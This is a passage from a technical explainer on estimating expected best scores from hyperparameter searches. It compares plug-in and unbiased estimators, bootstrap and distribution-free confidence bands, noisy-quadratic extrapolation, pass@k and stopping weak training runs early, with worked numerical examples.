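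The 2019 paper's formula for the observed distribution has a misprint. It divides by *n*, the budget, where it should divide by *B*, the number of observed runs. Taken literally, the formula would use only two of the runs to estimate the best of two. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) cite inaccuracies in the original and repeat the derivation in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, correctly dividing by *B*.

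### A worked example

The five invented scores from earlier, 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78, show how the weights change. Here *B* is 5.

| Budget | Weight of 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.78 | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.670 |
| *n* = 2 | 4% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 36% | 0.705 |
| *n* = 3 | 0.8% | 5.6% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 48.8% | 0.726 |
| *n* = 5 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 6.8% | 25.0% | 67.2% | 0.750 |

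For *n* = 1, the estimate is the mean. We can check the weights for *n* = 2 by counting. If we draw two of the five scores at random, allowing repeats, there are 25 ordered pairs. The highest score, 0.78, appears in nine of them, so its weight is 9/25, or 36%.

The curve ends at 0.750, below the best run's score of 0.78, because five draws with repetition miss the top score about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The curve never rises above the observed best because each point is a weighted average of the observed scores. With many runs, the top score's weight at *n* = *B* settles at about 63%.

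One team's best run reached 0.78, while 0.750 is an estimate of the best score other teams would get, on average, from five new runs. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this kind of estimate tends to be somewhat too low.

The gains also shrink as the budget grows. Bajgar and colleagues calculate that the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54, if scores follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs is expected to score about 2.3 points higher than a single run, and five more runs add less than one point.

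### Why use a formula instead of resampling?

Before 2019, researchers who wanted this average usually used the bootstrap. They drew *n* of their *B* scores at random with replacement, noted the highest, repeated this many times and averaged the results. With more repetitions, that average approaches the exact value, which the formula above gives without the random error of resampling. In the five-score example with *n* = 2, a bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions would typically miss the exact answer of 0.705 by about 0.002.

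That error is small, and more repetitions would make it smaller. The larger error comes from having only *B* runs, and Card and colleagues note that it is the same for both methods. If the five observed runs happened to score unusually high, the formula will give a precise answer that is too high.

The same weights give the standard deviation of the best score, which is calculated by subtracting the square of the expected best from the weighted sum of the squared scores and taking the square root. In the example, it is 0.063 for *n* = 2 and 0.046 for *n* = 5. It measures how much the best score would vary between teams with the same budget. A separate confidence band is needed to show how uncertain the curve itself is.

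Shading that shows the standard deviation can extend above the highest observed score, as it would at *n* = 5, with an upper edge of 0.796. Card and colleagues recommend shading only the range of observed scores.

### Which searches does the formula fit?

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if no run's result influences the settings of another. Repeating one recipe with new seeds meets this condition, and so does random search, which draws each setting from fixed ranges regardless of earlier results.

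Manual search does not meet the formula's assumption that runs are independent. A researcher who sees that a low learning rate worked well will probably try a lower one next. Bayesian optimization automates this process by using earlier scores to choose the next setting. Later runs therefore tend to be better than earlier ones under both methods. When they are, the mean over all runs, which the formula gives for *n* = 1, is higher than a newcomer could expect from a first attempt. An accurate curve for such a search would require repeating the whole search many times, which Teja S and colleagues consider practically infeasible.

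Stopping weak runs early can also make runs depend on each other if the program compares them to decide which to stop. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) gives the example of Hyperband, a variant of random search that abandons weak runs. The formula would apply to Hyperband if researchers fixed the stopping thresholds in advance.

### Varying seeds and hyperparameters together or apart

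The formula works for any source of variation, so the meaning of the curve depends on what changed between runs. If only the seed changed, as in the 2020 fine-tuning study, the curve shows what a user gains by retraining with the same hyperparameters. If each run had new hyperparameters and a new seed, the curve shows what a user gains from a hyperparameter search, and each score also depends on the seed. Card and colleagues account for this by treating the seed as another hyperparameter.

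The two kinds of curve can differ a lot for the same model. Bajgar and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model 370 times with fixed hyperparameters, and the middle half of the accuracies spanned 1.2 points. In 197 runs with random hyperparameters, the middle half spanned 2.9 points. A curve from the random hyperparameters would therefore usually start lower and rise further, and comparing it with another model's seeds-only curve would be a mistake.

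Hyperparameters usually affect scores more than seeds do across a whole search, but the difference is smaller among the best runs. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared the two effects in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, a study of agents that learn to act from recorded data. Scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal.

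If scores differ no more between the top settings than between seeds, the winner of a search with one run per setting probably scored well partly because of a lucky seed. Anyone who reuses those settings to retrain the model will tend to get a lower score.

### Converting runs into hours

A budget measured in runs is misleading when one model takes much longer to train than another. The usual remedy is to multiply the number of runs by the model's average training time, which stretches the curve horizontally without changing its height. Card and colleagues did this when they compared ways of using ELMo. The same conversion works for rental costs or the number of arithmetic operations.

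Using the average is an approximation, because training time often depends on the hyperparameters. A run with more layers or more epochs takes longer and may also score higher. A fixed number of hours would then allow either many quick runs or a few slow ones, so the number of runs would no longer be independent of their scores. Teja S and colleagues counted runs for this reason. They also simulated 1,000 searches under a time limit on each task and reached the same conclusions, so the approximation made little difference in their case.

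### Three case studies

Card and colleagues applied the method to published comparisons of models, using random search throughout.

The first comparison used SST-5, a version of the film-review task with five labels from very negative to very positive. It included 50 trials of logistic regression, a simple model that here used only word counts, and 50 of a convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns of words. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 runs, and the network did for larger budgets. The network needed 16 runs to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%.

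The winner therefore depends on how many runs a team does, but the network's final advantage was small. Its best run scored 40.5% and the best logistic regression scored 39.8%, a difference of about eight of the 1,101 validation sentences. By the formula for test-set noise given earlier, each score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points from the choice of sentences alone. Earlier studies, which also found that a well-tuned network wins on this kind of task, are better evidence for the network than the 0.7-point gap.

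Measuring the budget in time would favor logistic regression. It took 1.56 seconds per run on an ordinary processor, while the network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor. All 50 logistic regression runs would take as long as two network runs, so the network would need well over 10 runs' worth of time to catch up.

A more complex model can outperform a simple one even at small budgets. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues returned to SST-5 and ran 100 trials each of a convolutional network and a different linear model, which used word vectors instead of counts. The network had the higher expected accuracy at every budget.

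In the second case study, Card and colleagues estimated how many runs it takes, on average, to match a published score. They used SciTail, a dataset of science questions turned into pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. SciTail's creators had compared four models and concluded that their own, DGEM, was the best. Card and colleagues ran 100 trials of each. The simplest model, which measures how many words and phrases the two sentences share, needed 2 runs to match its published score, while DGEM needed 20.

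This suggests that the simple model had received much less tuning than DGEM before the original comparison. All four models beat their published scores when given more runs, and the ranking changed. The best runs of the two other neural models reached 82.8% and 82.7%, while DGEM and the simple model both reached 81.2%.

The third case was BiDAF, a model that answers a question by marking the answer in a passage of text. On SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it took 55 runs for the expected score to match the published one. Card and colleagues put this at about 18 days on one graphics processor, though the average training time they list, 8.8 hours, gives about 20 days. The original BiDAF paper did not report a tuning budget or method.

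The totals in this table multiply the number of runs by the average training time.

| Model and task | Runs observed | Runs needed to reach the target | Average time per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, SST-5 (target 39.5%) | 50 | 16 | 39 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Word overlap, SciTail (published score) | 100 | 2 | 137 seconds | 5 minutes |
| DGEM, SciTail (published score) | 100 | 20 | 17 minutes | 5.6 hours |
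| BiDAF, SQuAD (published score) | 128 | 55 | 8.8 hours | 20 days |

These figures are a rough guide to how much computation a newcomer would need to reach the published score by random search. They do not estimate how much the original teams used. Card and colleagues suspect that those teams tuned their models by hand, and an experienced researcher might find good settings in far fewer runs. The figures also depend on the ranges searched, which Card and colleagues had to choose themselves because the SciTail paper did not report any.

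### How large must a budget be before the ranking settles?

Similar reversals occur when researchers choose how many hyperparameters to tune. Teja S and colleagues compared tuning only the Adam optimizer's learning rate with tuning all four of its hyperparameters. On every classification task they tried, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results for budgets of up to 16 runs. With more runs, tuning all four did better on some tasks. A larger search space contains better settings, but a short search is less likely to find them.

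A comparison of two algorithms can still be unreliable after both curves have flattened. In Omi and colleagues' experiments, which gave most algorithms about 200 trials per dataset, the best scores on robotics and other tasks with continuous movements gained little after 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. When the leading methods are close together, a small late gain can change their order. On Atari games, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, although the scores kept improving.

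A comparison between models with unequal tuning budgets is still informative if the model with the smaller budget wins, because tuning it more would not change the result. If the model with the larger budget wins, the extra tuning may be the reason. Card and colleagues give the example of an older language model that another team had tuned over 1,500 rounds. If a new model with a smaller budget beat it, that would show the new model is better, but if the new model lost, nobody could tell whether the model or the budget was the cause.

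### What can't the curve show?

The curve gives no information about budgets larger than *B*. In the worked example, the formula still gives 0.78 for *n* = 50 from five runs, but only because the highest observed score gets nearly all the weight. The estimate cannot account for a sixth run that would score 0.80, so every such curve flattens eventually, even if further search would find much better settings.

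Going further requires an assumption about the unseen scores. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) argue that average error rises quadratically as the settings move a short way from the optimum, and that seeds add normally distributed noise. The distribution of the best scores would then have a specific form with four parameters to estimate, including the best achievable average score and the size of the seed noise.

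They checked the noise assumption by retraining eight settings of an image classifier 128 times each. The scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst settings. The standard deviation was roughly constant, at about 0.12 points, for the better settings and larger for the poor ones.

They then fitted the distribution to 48 runs of each of three models and compared the predicted curves with the results of 1,024 runs. The confidence bands remained informative beyond 48 runs, whereas bands without the assumption stopped being useful after 8. This result is promising, but it rests on one sample of 48 runs per model, and the researchers judged by eye where the quadratic shape began. The largest search in the original case studies had 128 runs, so the method would have been feasible there.

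The curve also doesn't estimate test performance. The validation scores both select the best run and measure it, so a run that happens to suit the validation examples raises the curve. Bajgar and colleagues propose a variant that ranks the runs by validation score but averages their test scores, using the same weights as the curve.

Finally, Lourie and colleagues write that "fair comparisons need fair search spaces", so two curves with the same number of runs are not fairly comparable if their search spaces differ. Suppose the five scores in the worked example came from five learning rates, and an experienced user would never try the two rates that scored lowest. Leaving those two out would raise the expected score of a single run from 0.67 to 0.71, with no change to the model.

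A new model is at a disadvantage because years of other people's experience have narrowed the hyperparameter ranges for popular models. Card and colleagues see no simple way to correct for this and ask researchers to report the ranges they searched. Teja S and colleagues go further and treat the ranges as part of the method, defining an optimizer as an update rule plus a distribution for its hyperparameters. They use the same distribution for every task. To set it, they searched very wide ranges and kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result. They did not count this initial search toward any optimizer's tuning budget, reasoning that later users can reuse the result.

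## How far can an expected-performance curve be trusted?

An expected-performance curve is fairly reliable for budgets much smaller than the number of observed runs. For budgets near that number, the curve depends on a few top scores and can be badly wrong. The choice of formula, which researchers argued about first, usually matters less than chance variation in the runs, which a confidence band can show.

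### Why is the plug-in estimate too low?

The plug-in estimator, V, treats the *B* observed scores as the only possible scores and calculates the average best score from *n* draws with replacement. Drawing the same run again can't improve the best score, as a new run could.

Tang and colleagues removed the repeats in 2020. Their estimator, U, averages the best score over every set of *n* different runs:

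U = Σ *v*(*i*) × C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(*B*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The weight of *v*(*i*) is the share of sets in which it is the highest score, since the other *n* − 1 runs must then come from the *i* − 1 runs below it.

The five scores from earlier (0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78) form ten pairs. The highest score is 0.78 in four of them, 0.70 in three, 0.65 in two and 0.62 in one. Averaging these ten maxima gives a U of 0.714 for *n* = 2, compared with 0.705 for V.

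The proof that V is too low has two steps. First, U is correct on average, because any *n* different runs are a fair sample of *n* independent runs, and averaging over many such sets doesn't change the expected value. Second, V is never higher than U, because it gives more weight to low scores. The total weight of the lowest *k* scores is (*k*/*B*)ⁿ in V. In U it is

*k*/*B* × (*k* − 1)/(*B* − 1) × … × (*k* − *n* + 1)/(*B* − *n* + 1).

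When *k* is less than *B*, every factor after the first is smaller than *k*/*B*, so for *n* > 1 the product is smaller than (*k*/*B*)ⁿ. In the example, the lowest three scores get 36% of the weight in V and 30% in U. Since this holds for every *k* below *B*, V equals U only when *n* = 1 or all the scores are equal.

This criticism is correct, and later papers accept it. However, the bias is small when *n* is small and grows as *n* approaches *B*. For *n* = 2, V is a weighted average of U and the mean score, with weight 1/*B* on the mean, so with 50 runs the bias is only 2% of the expected gain from a second run. If 30 scores are drawn from a normal distribution, V underestimates the expected best of 30 by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

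The bias can also reverse a comparison, because it is larger for models with more variable scores. Tang and colleagues simulated searches for two document classifiers, an LSTM (which reads a text word by word) and a simpler network called an MLP. The simulations used smoothed results from about 150 real runs of each. The LSTM was harder to tune but better at large budgets. The amount of smoothing suggests that its scores were about twelve times as spread out as the MLP's. With 25 runs per model, the average V curve wrongly put the MLP ahead for budgets of 20 to 25.

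Another of their tests is less convincing. They simulated searches of 50 runs, counted how often V fell below the true value, and found that underestimates soon outnumbered overestimates as *n* grew. They expected an unbiased estimator to fall below the true value exactly half the time, but an estimator can be correct on average and still be too low most of the time if its occasional overestimates are large.

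### Why does the bootstrap fail here?

A researcher might use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the curve is, recalculating it from many resamples of the *B* scores and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Lucic and colleagues used such intervals in a 2018 comparison of image-generating networks.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated searches of 50 runs, resampling each one 5,000 times. By *n* = 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Lourie and colleagues repeated the test with 4,096 simulated searches and found the same failure for both U and V, so removing the bias doesn't fix the intervals' low coverage.

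The main reason is that no resample can contain a score higher than the best observed one. If the true expected best of *n* is above that score, the interval must miss it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 runs is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and all 50 observed runs have about a 21% chance of falling below that level. The intervals could therefore contain the true value at most 79% of the time, however many resamples the researcher used.

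Tang and colleagues overstate this failure in a theorem, claiming that the largest gap between the estimated and true distributions of the best score approaches 1, the maximum possible, as *n* and *B* increase. They prove only that the gap is at least 1 − *F*(*v*)ⁿ, where *v* is the best observed score. This lower bound approaches 1 if *n* grows while *B* stays fixed. For continuous scores, however, it averages *n*/(*n* + *B*), which is at most one half on the part of the curve that researchers plot, where *n* is at most *B*. The proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem there. Even so, with 50 runs and *n* = 20, the average gap is at least about 0.29, which is large enough to matter.

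### Less bias or less noise?

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues replied that an estimator should also produce similar estimates from one set of runs to the next. They first showed how U and V are related. Both estimate the probability that the best of *n* runs scores no higher than the *k*th-lowest observed score. The estimate is the fraction of all possible selections of *n* runs that use only the lowest *k* scores. This fraction depends on whether a selection may repeat a run and whether the same runs in a different order count as a different selection.

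| Repeats allowed? | Order matters? | Selections of 2 runs from 5 | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25 | V |
| No | No | 10 | U |
| No | Yes | 20 | U |
| Yes | No | 15 | W |

When runs are drawn without repeats, counting their order makes no difference, because every set of *n* runs can be arranged in the same number of ways. With repeats, ignoring the order gives a third estimator, W. It gives equal weight to drawing 0.78 twice and to drawing 0.60 and 0.78 once each, although random drawing would produce the mixed pair twice as often. Dodge and colleagues proved that W is at least as biased as V. In the five-score example, all three estimators equal the mean score for one run but differ for larger *n*.

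| Budget | W | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 1 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| *n* = 2 | 0.699 | 0.705 | 0.714 |
| *n* = 3 | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.743 |
| *n* = 5 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.780 |

The estimators U, V and W were compared by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value. This equals the squared bias plus the variance, so a biased estimator can still have a lower error than an unbiased one if it varies less. In a simulation that drew scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and repeated a 30-run search 10,000 times, U had the highest variance, W had the lowest variance, and V had the lowest mean squared error.

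A calculation for *n* = 30 shows why. U is the best of the 30 scores, which has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so its variance is about 12. V is too low by about 1.4 points on average, so its squared bias is about 2. V therefore has the lower mean squared error if its variance is lower than U's by more than about a sixth.

Dodge and colleagues then tested how often each estimator leads to choosing the wrong model. They had run a convolutional network and a linear model 100 times each on SST-5. From these runs, they repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 per model and compared the estimated best scores. The network had scored higher at every budget on the full data, so they counted any sample that favored the linear model as an error. U made the most errors, and Dodge and colleagues recommended V.

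We can infer little about most of the curve from that result, because every comparison used *n* = *B*. At that point, U depends only on the best run, and reporting only the best run is the practice that expected validation performance is meant to replace. At small budgets the estimators give nearly the same values, and with all 100 runs the three curves look much alike.

The paper also contains a discrepancy. Its appendix lists the best validation accuracy as 41.3% for the network and 42.7% for the linear model. If those figures are right, the linear model was ahead at *n* = 100, where U equals the best score, and some of the results counted as errors were not errors. The simulation doesn't depend on these figures, so the argument about variance still holds.

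### When is the unbiased estimator the better choice?

U is now also the standard estimator of pass@*k*, which researchers often report for language models. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* answers to a question is correct. If a model answers a question *K* times and *M* of the answers are correct, the usual estimate is 1 − C(*K* − *M*, *k*)/C(*K*, *k*). This is U with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

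*ProofOptimizer* (2025), on training language models to simplify proofs, uses the same weights for scores that can take any value. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses them, under the name best-of-*k*.

Suppose one of ten answers is correct and *k* is 5. U gives 50%, because half of all sets of five answers contain the correct one. V gives 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Averaging such estimates over the many questions in a benchmark reduces the noise of U but not the bias of V.

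The analysis in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) can be used to estimate that noise. For a question with success rate *p* and a large number of answers *K*, the variance is about *k*²*p*(1 − *p*)²ᵏ⁻¹/*K*. Its maximum over *p* is roughly 0.18*k*/*K*. With *K* = 4*k*, the standard error could reach about 21 points on one question, but only about 2 points on the average of 100 questions. According to *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), two to four times *k* answers are enough for a stable estimate.

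A hyperparameter search usually produces one curve for one model and dataset, so there are no other curves to average it with, and V's lower variance is an advantage. Someone who averages curves over many tasks has a better reason to use U.

### Two samples, two winners

Lourie and colleagues showed in 2024 that the choice between the U and V estimators can be a minor issue. They drew two samples of 25 runs from the results for the LSTM and the MLP. In the first sample, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 runs under V and after 13 under U. In the second, the LSTM never caught up under either estimator.

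A researcher with only one of these samples would have had no warning. If U and V disagree about the winner, the data are too weak to decide, but their agreement doesn't make a conclusion safe, because both use the same scores and an unrepresentative sample skews both. Lourie and colleagues' confidence bands, even at only the 50% level, showed that 25 runs were too few to settle the question.

### How do the confidence bands work?

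Their method puts limits on *F*, the distribution of a single run's score, and converts these into limits on the whole curve.

1. Sort the *B* scores. If scores are continuous, the share of all possible runs that score below the *i*th-lowest one follows a known distribution, Beta(*i*, *B* + 1 − *i*), whatever the model. With five runs, for example, there is a 5% chance that the best one is below the 55th percentile of all possible runs. The plug-in estimate would put it at the 100th.
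2. Find an interval for each of these shares, and widen the intervals until all of them hold at once with the chosen probability. A computer can find the right width by simulating uniform random numbers, because the answer doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.
3. Extend the limits to the values between the observed scores. This is possible because *F* never falls as the score rises.
4. Raise both limits to the power *n*. If *F* lies between them, then *F*ⁿ, the distribution of the best of *n* runs, lies between their *n*th powers.
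5. Read off the scores at which these powers reach 0.5. They are the limits for the median best score. The upper limit on *F* gives the lower edge of the band, because a higher *F* means that more runs score badly.

For *n* = 10, the last step looks for the score that 93.3% of single runs don't exceed, since 0.933¹⁰ is 0.5.

The band covers the whole curve at once, so a researcher can use it to find the budget where one model overtakes another. Separate 95% intervals at each budget would miss some part of the curve more than 5% of the time. Lourie and colleagues simulated 1,024 searches of 48 runs, based on real results from two language models, and found that the bands contained the entire true curve as often as they should.

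Lourie and colleagues' guarantee requires continuous scores, but accuracy moves in steps. This hardly matters on MNLI, which has 9,815 examples, so each one changes accuracy by only 0.01 points. On RTE, each example changes it by 0.36 points, and ties are common. The simulation used smoothed scores, so it didn't test this case. For scores that move in steps, Lourie and colleagues recommend a more cautious band based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and they leave open whether their own band is safe for such scores.

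The method is available in opda, a free Python library. The library also calculates the U and V curves and offers simpler bands, including one that adds the same margin above and below the observed distribution at every point. That margin is too wide at the top of the distribution, the part that matters most for a curve of best scores. With 48 runs at 80% confidence, the simplest version has an upper limit only for budgets of up to 4, about half the range of the recommended band.

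### How many runs does a useful band need?

At larger budgets, the data no longer limit the band's upper edge, so it becomes the highest possible score, such as 100% accuracy. The best observed run might be at only the 90th percentile, for example, in which case the best of 20 new runs would probably beat it by an unknown amount.

Lourie and colleagues measured when the upper edge of the confidence band disappears for DeBERTaV3, a successor to BERT that they fine-tuned on MNLI. At 80% confidence, bounding the curve up to *n* runs took about 6.25*n* runs. The ratio should apply to other models with continuous scores, because that point depends on the number of runs and the confidence level, not on the scores.

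*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) compared two models on SST-5 with 50 runs each and estimated that the better model changes at about 10 runs, but 50 runs are enough to put an upper limit on the curve only for the first eight. The paper also estimated that BiDAF, a question-answering model, needs 55 runs to match its published score. Its 128 runs of BiDAF could show at most that a typical search needs more than about 20. An upper limit at 55 would take about 344 runs.

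The lower edge doesn't disappear in the same way, so a researcher with few runs can still show that a method reaches a certain score within a given budget, even if they can't rule out a much higher one.

DeBERTaV3 took about 4.1 hours per run on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 48 runs in Lourie and colleagues' main example would take eight days, and bounding the curve over its first 20 runs would take about three weeks.

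Some differences are large enough to show up in a small search. With 48 runs each, the 80% bands for DeBERTaV3 and the original DeBERTa didn't overlap. Lourie and colleagues call this strong evidence that the newer model is better at every budget. Strictly, 48 runs support that claim only for budgets of up to about eight runs, but the full set of 1,024 runs per model produced similar results.

They tentatively suggest calling the evidence "weak" if one model's band excludes the other's estimated curve, and "fair" if each band excludes the other's curve. By this rule, they found only weak evidence that DeBERTaV3 does better with the usual three epochs than with a tuned number of epochs, after adjusting for computing time. With 245 runs per option, the evidence was still weak and the difference small.

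A confidence band accounts for random variation between runs, but not for the choice of validation examples, because every run uses the same ones. The band also depends on the hyperparameter ranges. As Omi and colleagues point out, more seeds can't make up for a poorly explored search space. Converting runs into hours or epochs adds another uncertainty, because the band treats the average number of hours or epochs per run as exact, according to opda's *Examples*.

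### Is the median better than the mean?

Dodge et al. and Tang et al. estimated the mean best score, whereas Lourie et al. recommend the median. The median is easy to interpret because half of all searches do better and half do worse. The mean is an average over many searches, though most people run only one, and a few very good or bad searches can pull it away from the typical result.

The median is also easier to bound than the mean, because it depends on one point of the distribution, while the mean depends on all of it, including parts that no observed run reached. If the score has no upper limit, an extremely rare but enormous value could make the mean arbitrarily large, so its band has no upper edge. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which gives the mean's band an upper edge, but the band still narrows more slowly than the median's. It is also wider than the stated confidence requires.

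When there are few runs, the estimated median rises in jumps. For the five example scores, it is 0.65 for one run, 0.70 for two or three, and 0.78 for four or more. The mean rises smoothly and uses more of the data. The median is better for a single search, but the mean may be better for someone who repeats many searches and cares about their average result.

### Extrapolating beyond the observed runs

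The bands need so many runs because they don't assume any shape for the score distribution. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues proposed a shape that could be assumed, a four-parameter distribution they call the noisy quadratic.

They start from the best settings in the search space, whose average error is α. Because the extra error grows with the square of the distance from them, the settings with an average error below some level *y* form an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √(*y* − α). If γ hyperparameters affect the error, its volume is proportional to (*y* − α) raised to the power γ/2. Random search samples this small region almost evenly, so the chance of landing inside follows the same rule:

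P(average error ≤ *y*) = ((*y* − α)/(β − α))^(γ/2),

where β sets how quickly the probability rises. The observed error adds normally distributed seed noise with standard deviation σ.

A search improves more slowly when γ is larger. Ignoring noise, halving the remaining gap to the best error takes 2^(γ/2) times as many runs, which is twice as many if γ is 2 and eight times as many if γ is 6. Lourie and colleagues varied five hyperparameters for both DeBERTa models but estimated γ as only 1. For three image classifiers, they varied seven and estimated γ as only 2. Most of the hyperparameters therefore had little separate effect near the optimum, which helps explain why random search often works well with few runs.

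In tests with 1,024 runs per model, the formula closely fitted the best 44% of scores for a small language model, the best 57% for DeBERTaV3 and the best 34% for an image classifier. Since a search usually finds a score in this range within its first few runs, the formula described almost the entire curve.

The evidence for extrapolating is weaker, because it comes from only one sample of 48 runs per model. The new bands contained the true curve wherever the older bands did, but with three independent 80% bands, there is a 49% chance that at least one misses the true curve. A better test would repeat the extrapolation on many samples of 48 runs and count how often the bands contain the true curve, as the 2024 paper did for the bands without the assumption.

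The extrapolation also relies on several conditions.

- The best settings must lie inside the search range, and the error must change smoothly around them. A range that excludes the optimum gives a misleading estimate of the best possible score.
- The search must sample evenly near the optimum on a suitable scale, such as a logarithmic one for the learning rate.
- Seed noise must be normally distributed, with about the same standard deviation for all good settings. In Lourie and colleagues' tests, this held for the better settings of the image classifier but not for the worst, and they did not test it for the two language models.
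- Researchers choose by eye which scores are close enough to the optimum to follow the formula, so two of them could get different curves from the same runs.

Lourie and colleagues proved the formula only for searches without noise. Their theorem also assumes that every hyperparameter matters near the optimum. This assumption was false in all their experiments, and they suggest ignoring the hyperparameters that have no effect. For real, noisy searches, the main evidence for the formula is that it fits the data.

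opda fits the formula to the chosen scores and uses only the number of runs outside that range, so a very bad run has little influence on the result. It avoids the usual maximum-likelihood method, which can break down because the formula allows an infinitely high probability density at the edge of the range.

An extrapolated curve can also improve without the settings getting better. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a long enough search will eventually produce a validation error below α, the lowest average error that any settings can achieve. Beyond that point, the curve improves mostly because of lucky seeds.

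If only the seed varies, the formula reduces to the normal distribution of seed noise. Fine-tuning runs that diverge don't fit that distribution, because they form a separate cluster of low scores. Researchers can leave these runs out of the fit, or use the 2024 bands, which allow for such clusters but need more runs.

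## How can a fixed budget cover more seeds by stopping weak runs early?

A researcher with a fixed budget can try more seeds by stopping runs that look weak partway through training. Dodge and colleagues proposed a simple version in their 2020 fine-tuning study and found small gains on all four tasks. There is weaker evidence that the method can identify the best seeds as well as the failed runs.

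Dodge and colleagues use "early stopping" to mean stopping some runs in a group. The term more often means ending a single run once its validation score stops improving, without comparing it to other runs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) avoids the confusion by calling the first practice "early discarding".

### Start many runs, finish a few

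The researcher starts *t* runs with different seeds, validates them all after a fraction *f* of training, and finishes only the *p* runs with the highest scores. Measured in full runs, the cost is

*tf* + *p*(1 − *f*).

On MRPC, the best way to use a budget of 20 full runs was to start runs with 41 seeds, validate them after 30% of training and finish 11. The 41 partial runs use as much compute as 12.3 full runs, and finishing 11 of them uses another 7.7.

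Many combinations of *t*, *f* and *p* have the same cost. Dodge and colleagues compared them for budgets of 1 to 30 full runs and found similar best settings on all four tasks. With a budget of *x* full runs, they advise starting many runs and finishing about *x*/2. Stopping the weaker runs after 20% to 30% of training, which is less than one epoch, worked best on three tasks and well on the fourth. By the cost formula, this means starting about 2.2*x* to 3*x* runs.

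Finishing *x*/2 runs instead of only the early leader is a hedge, because a seed in fifth place after one epoch may still win.

### Do early scores predict final ones?

Dodge and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA, the ranking of runs partway through the first epoch already correlated highly with the final ranking. On SST, the correlation became high only after about two of the three epochs.

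*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives a general reason for such differences. Two runs can be reliably ranked only when each run's current score differs from its final score by less than half the gap between the two final scores. Runs that finish close together therefore need more training before anyone can rank them. On SST the final scores were close together, while on the small datasets the diverged runs finished far below the rest.

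Those diverged runs also make the correlations harder to interpret. Suppose 20% of runs diverge, and the early scores separate all of them from the other runs but carry no information about the order of those others. The rank correlation would still be 0.48, and it would be 0.75 if half the runs diverged. A high correlation could come mostly from separating failed runs from successful ones. The correlation among only the successful runs would be more informative.

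The published correlations also seem to use each run's best score so far. If so, a run that peaked early has the same score at both points, which automatically raises the correlation.

### How large is the gain?

Dodge and colleagues estimated the gain by simulating each setting 50,000 times, drawing from their 2,100 stored runs. They compared early stopping with spending the same budget on full runs and measured the relative reduction in error, where error is one minus the score. For example, if full runs scored 90%, a 5% reduction in error would raise the score to 90.5%. They describe the improvements as "small but reasonably consistent" across tasks.

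The gain from stopping weak runs early could hardly have been large. Even if early scores predicted final ones perfectly, the MRPC setting would only give the best of 41 runs instead of the best of 20. For normally distributed scores, that raises the expected best score by about 0.3 standard deviations.

The reported gains are also somewhat optimistic, because Dodge and colleagues used the same stored runs to choose the best setting for each budget and to measure its gain. Finishing every run is one of the settings (*p* = *t*), so a search that includes it can hardly do worse than the baseline. Drawing 50,000 times makes the simulation precise but adds no new runs. A fairer test would choose the setting on one task and measure the gain on another. The best settings are similar across tasks, which suggests that some of the gain would remain.

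The budget affects how much of the gain comes from discarding diverged runs. Suppose again that 20% of runs diverge. With a budget of two full runs, the chance that both diverge is 4%. Starting four runs and finishing only the best one after 30% of training uses as much compute as 1.9 full runs, and the chance that all four diverge is only 0.16%. If a diverged run scores 15 points lower than a normal one, this reduction in risk raises the average score by about 0.6 points.

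With a budget of 20 full runs, at least one success is almost certain. Stopping only the diverged runs would then free enough compute for about three extra seeds and raise the expected best score by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Any larger gain must come from ranking the successful runs correctly. This seems partly possible, because results on SST also improved even though Dodge and colleagues reported no diverged runs there.

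A better training recipe makes it much less necessary to stop weak runs early. With the corrected optimizer, Zhang and colleagues reliably got good results from only 5 or 10 runs.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

Dodge and colleagues adapted their 2020 scheme from methods for hyperparameter search. In one of these, successive halving, the researcher trains all the candidates briefly, drops the worst half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats this until one is left, whereas the 2020 scheme drops candidates only once.

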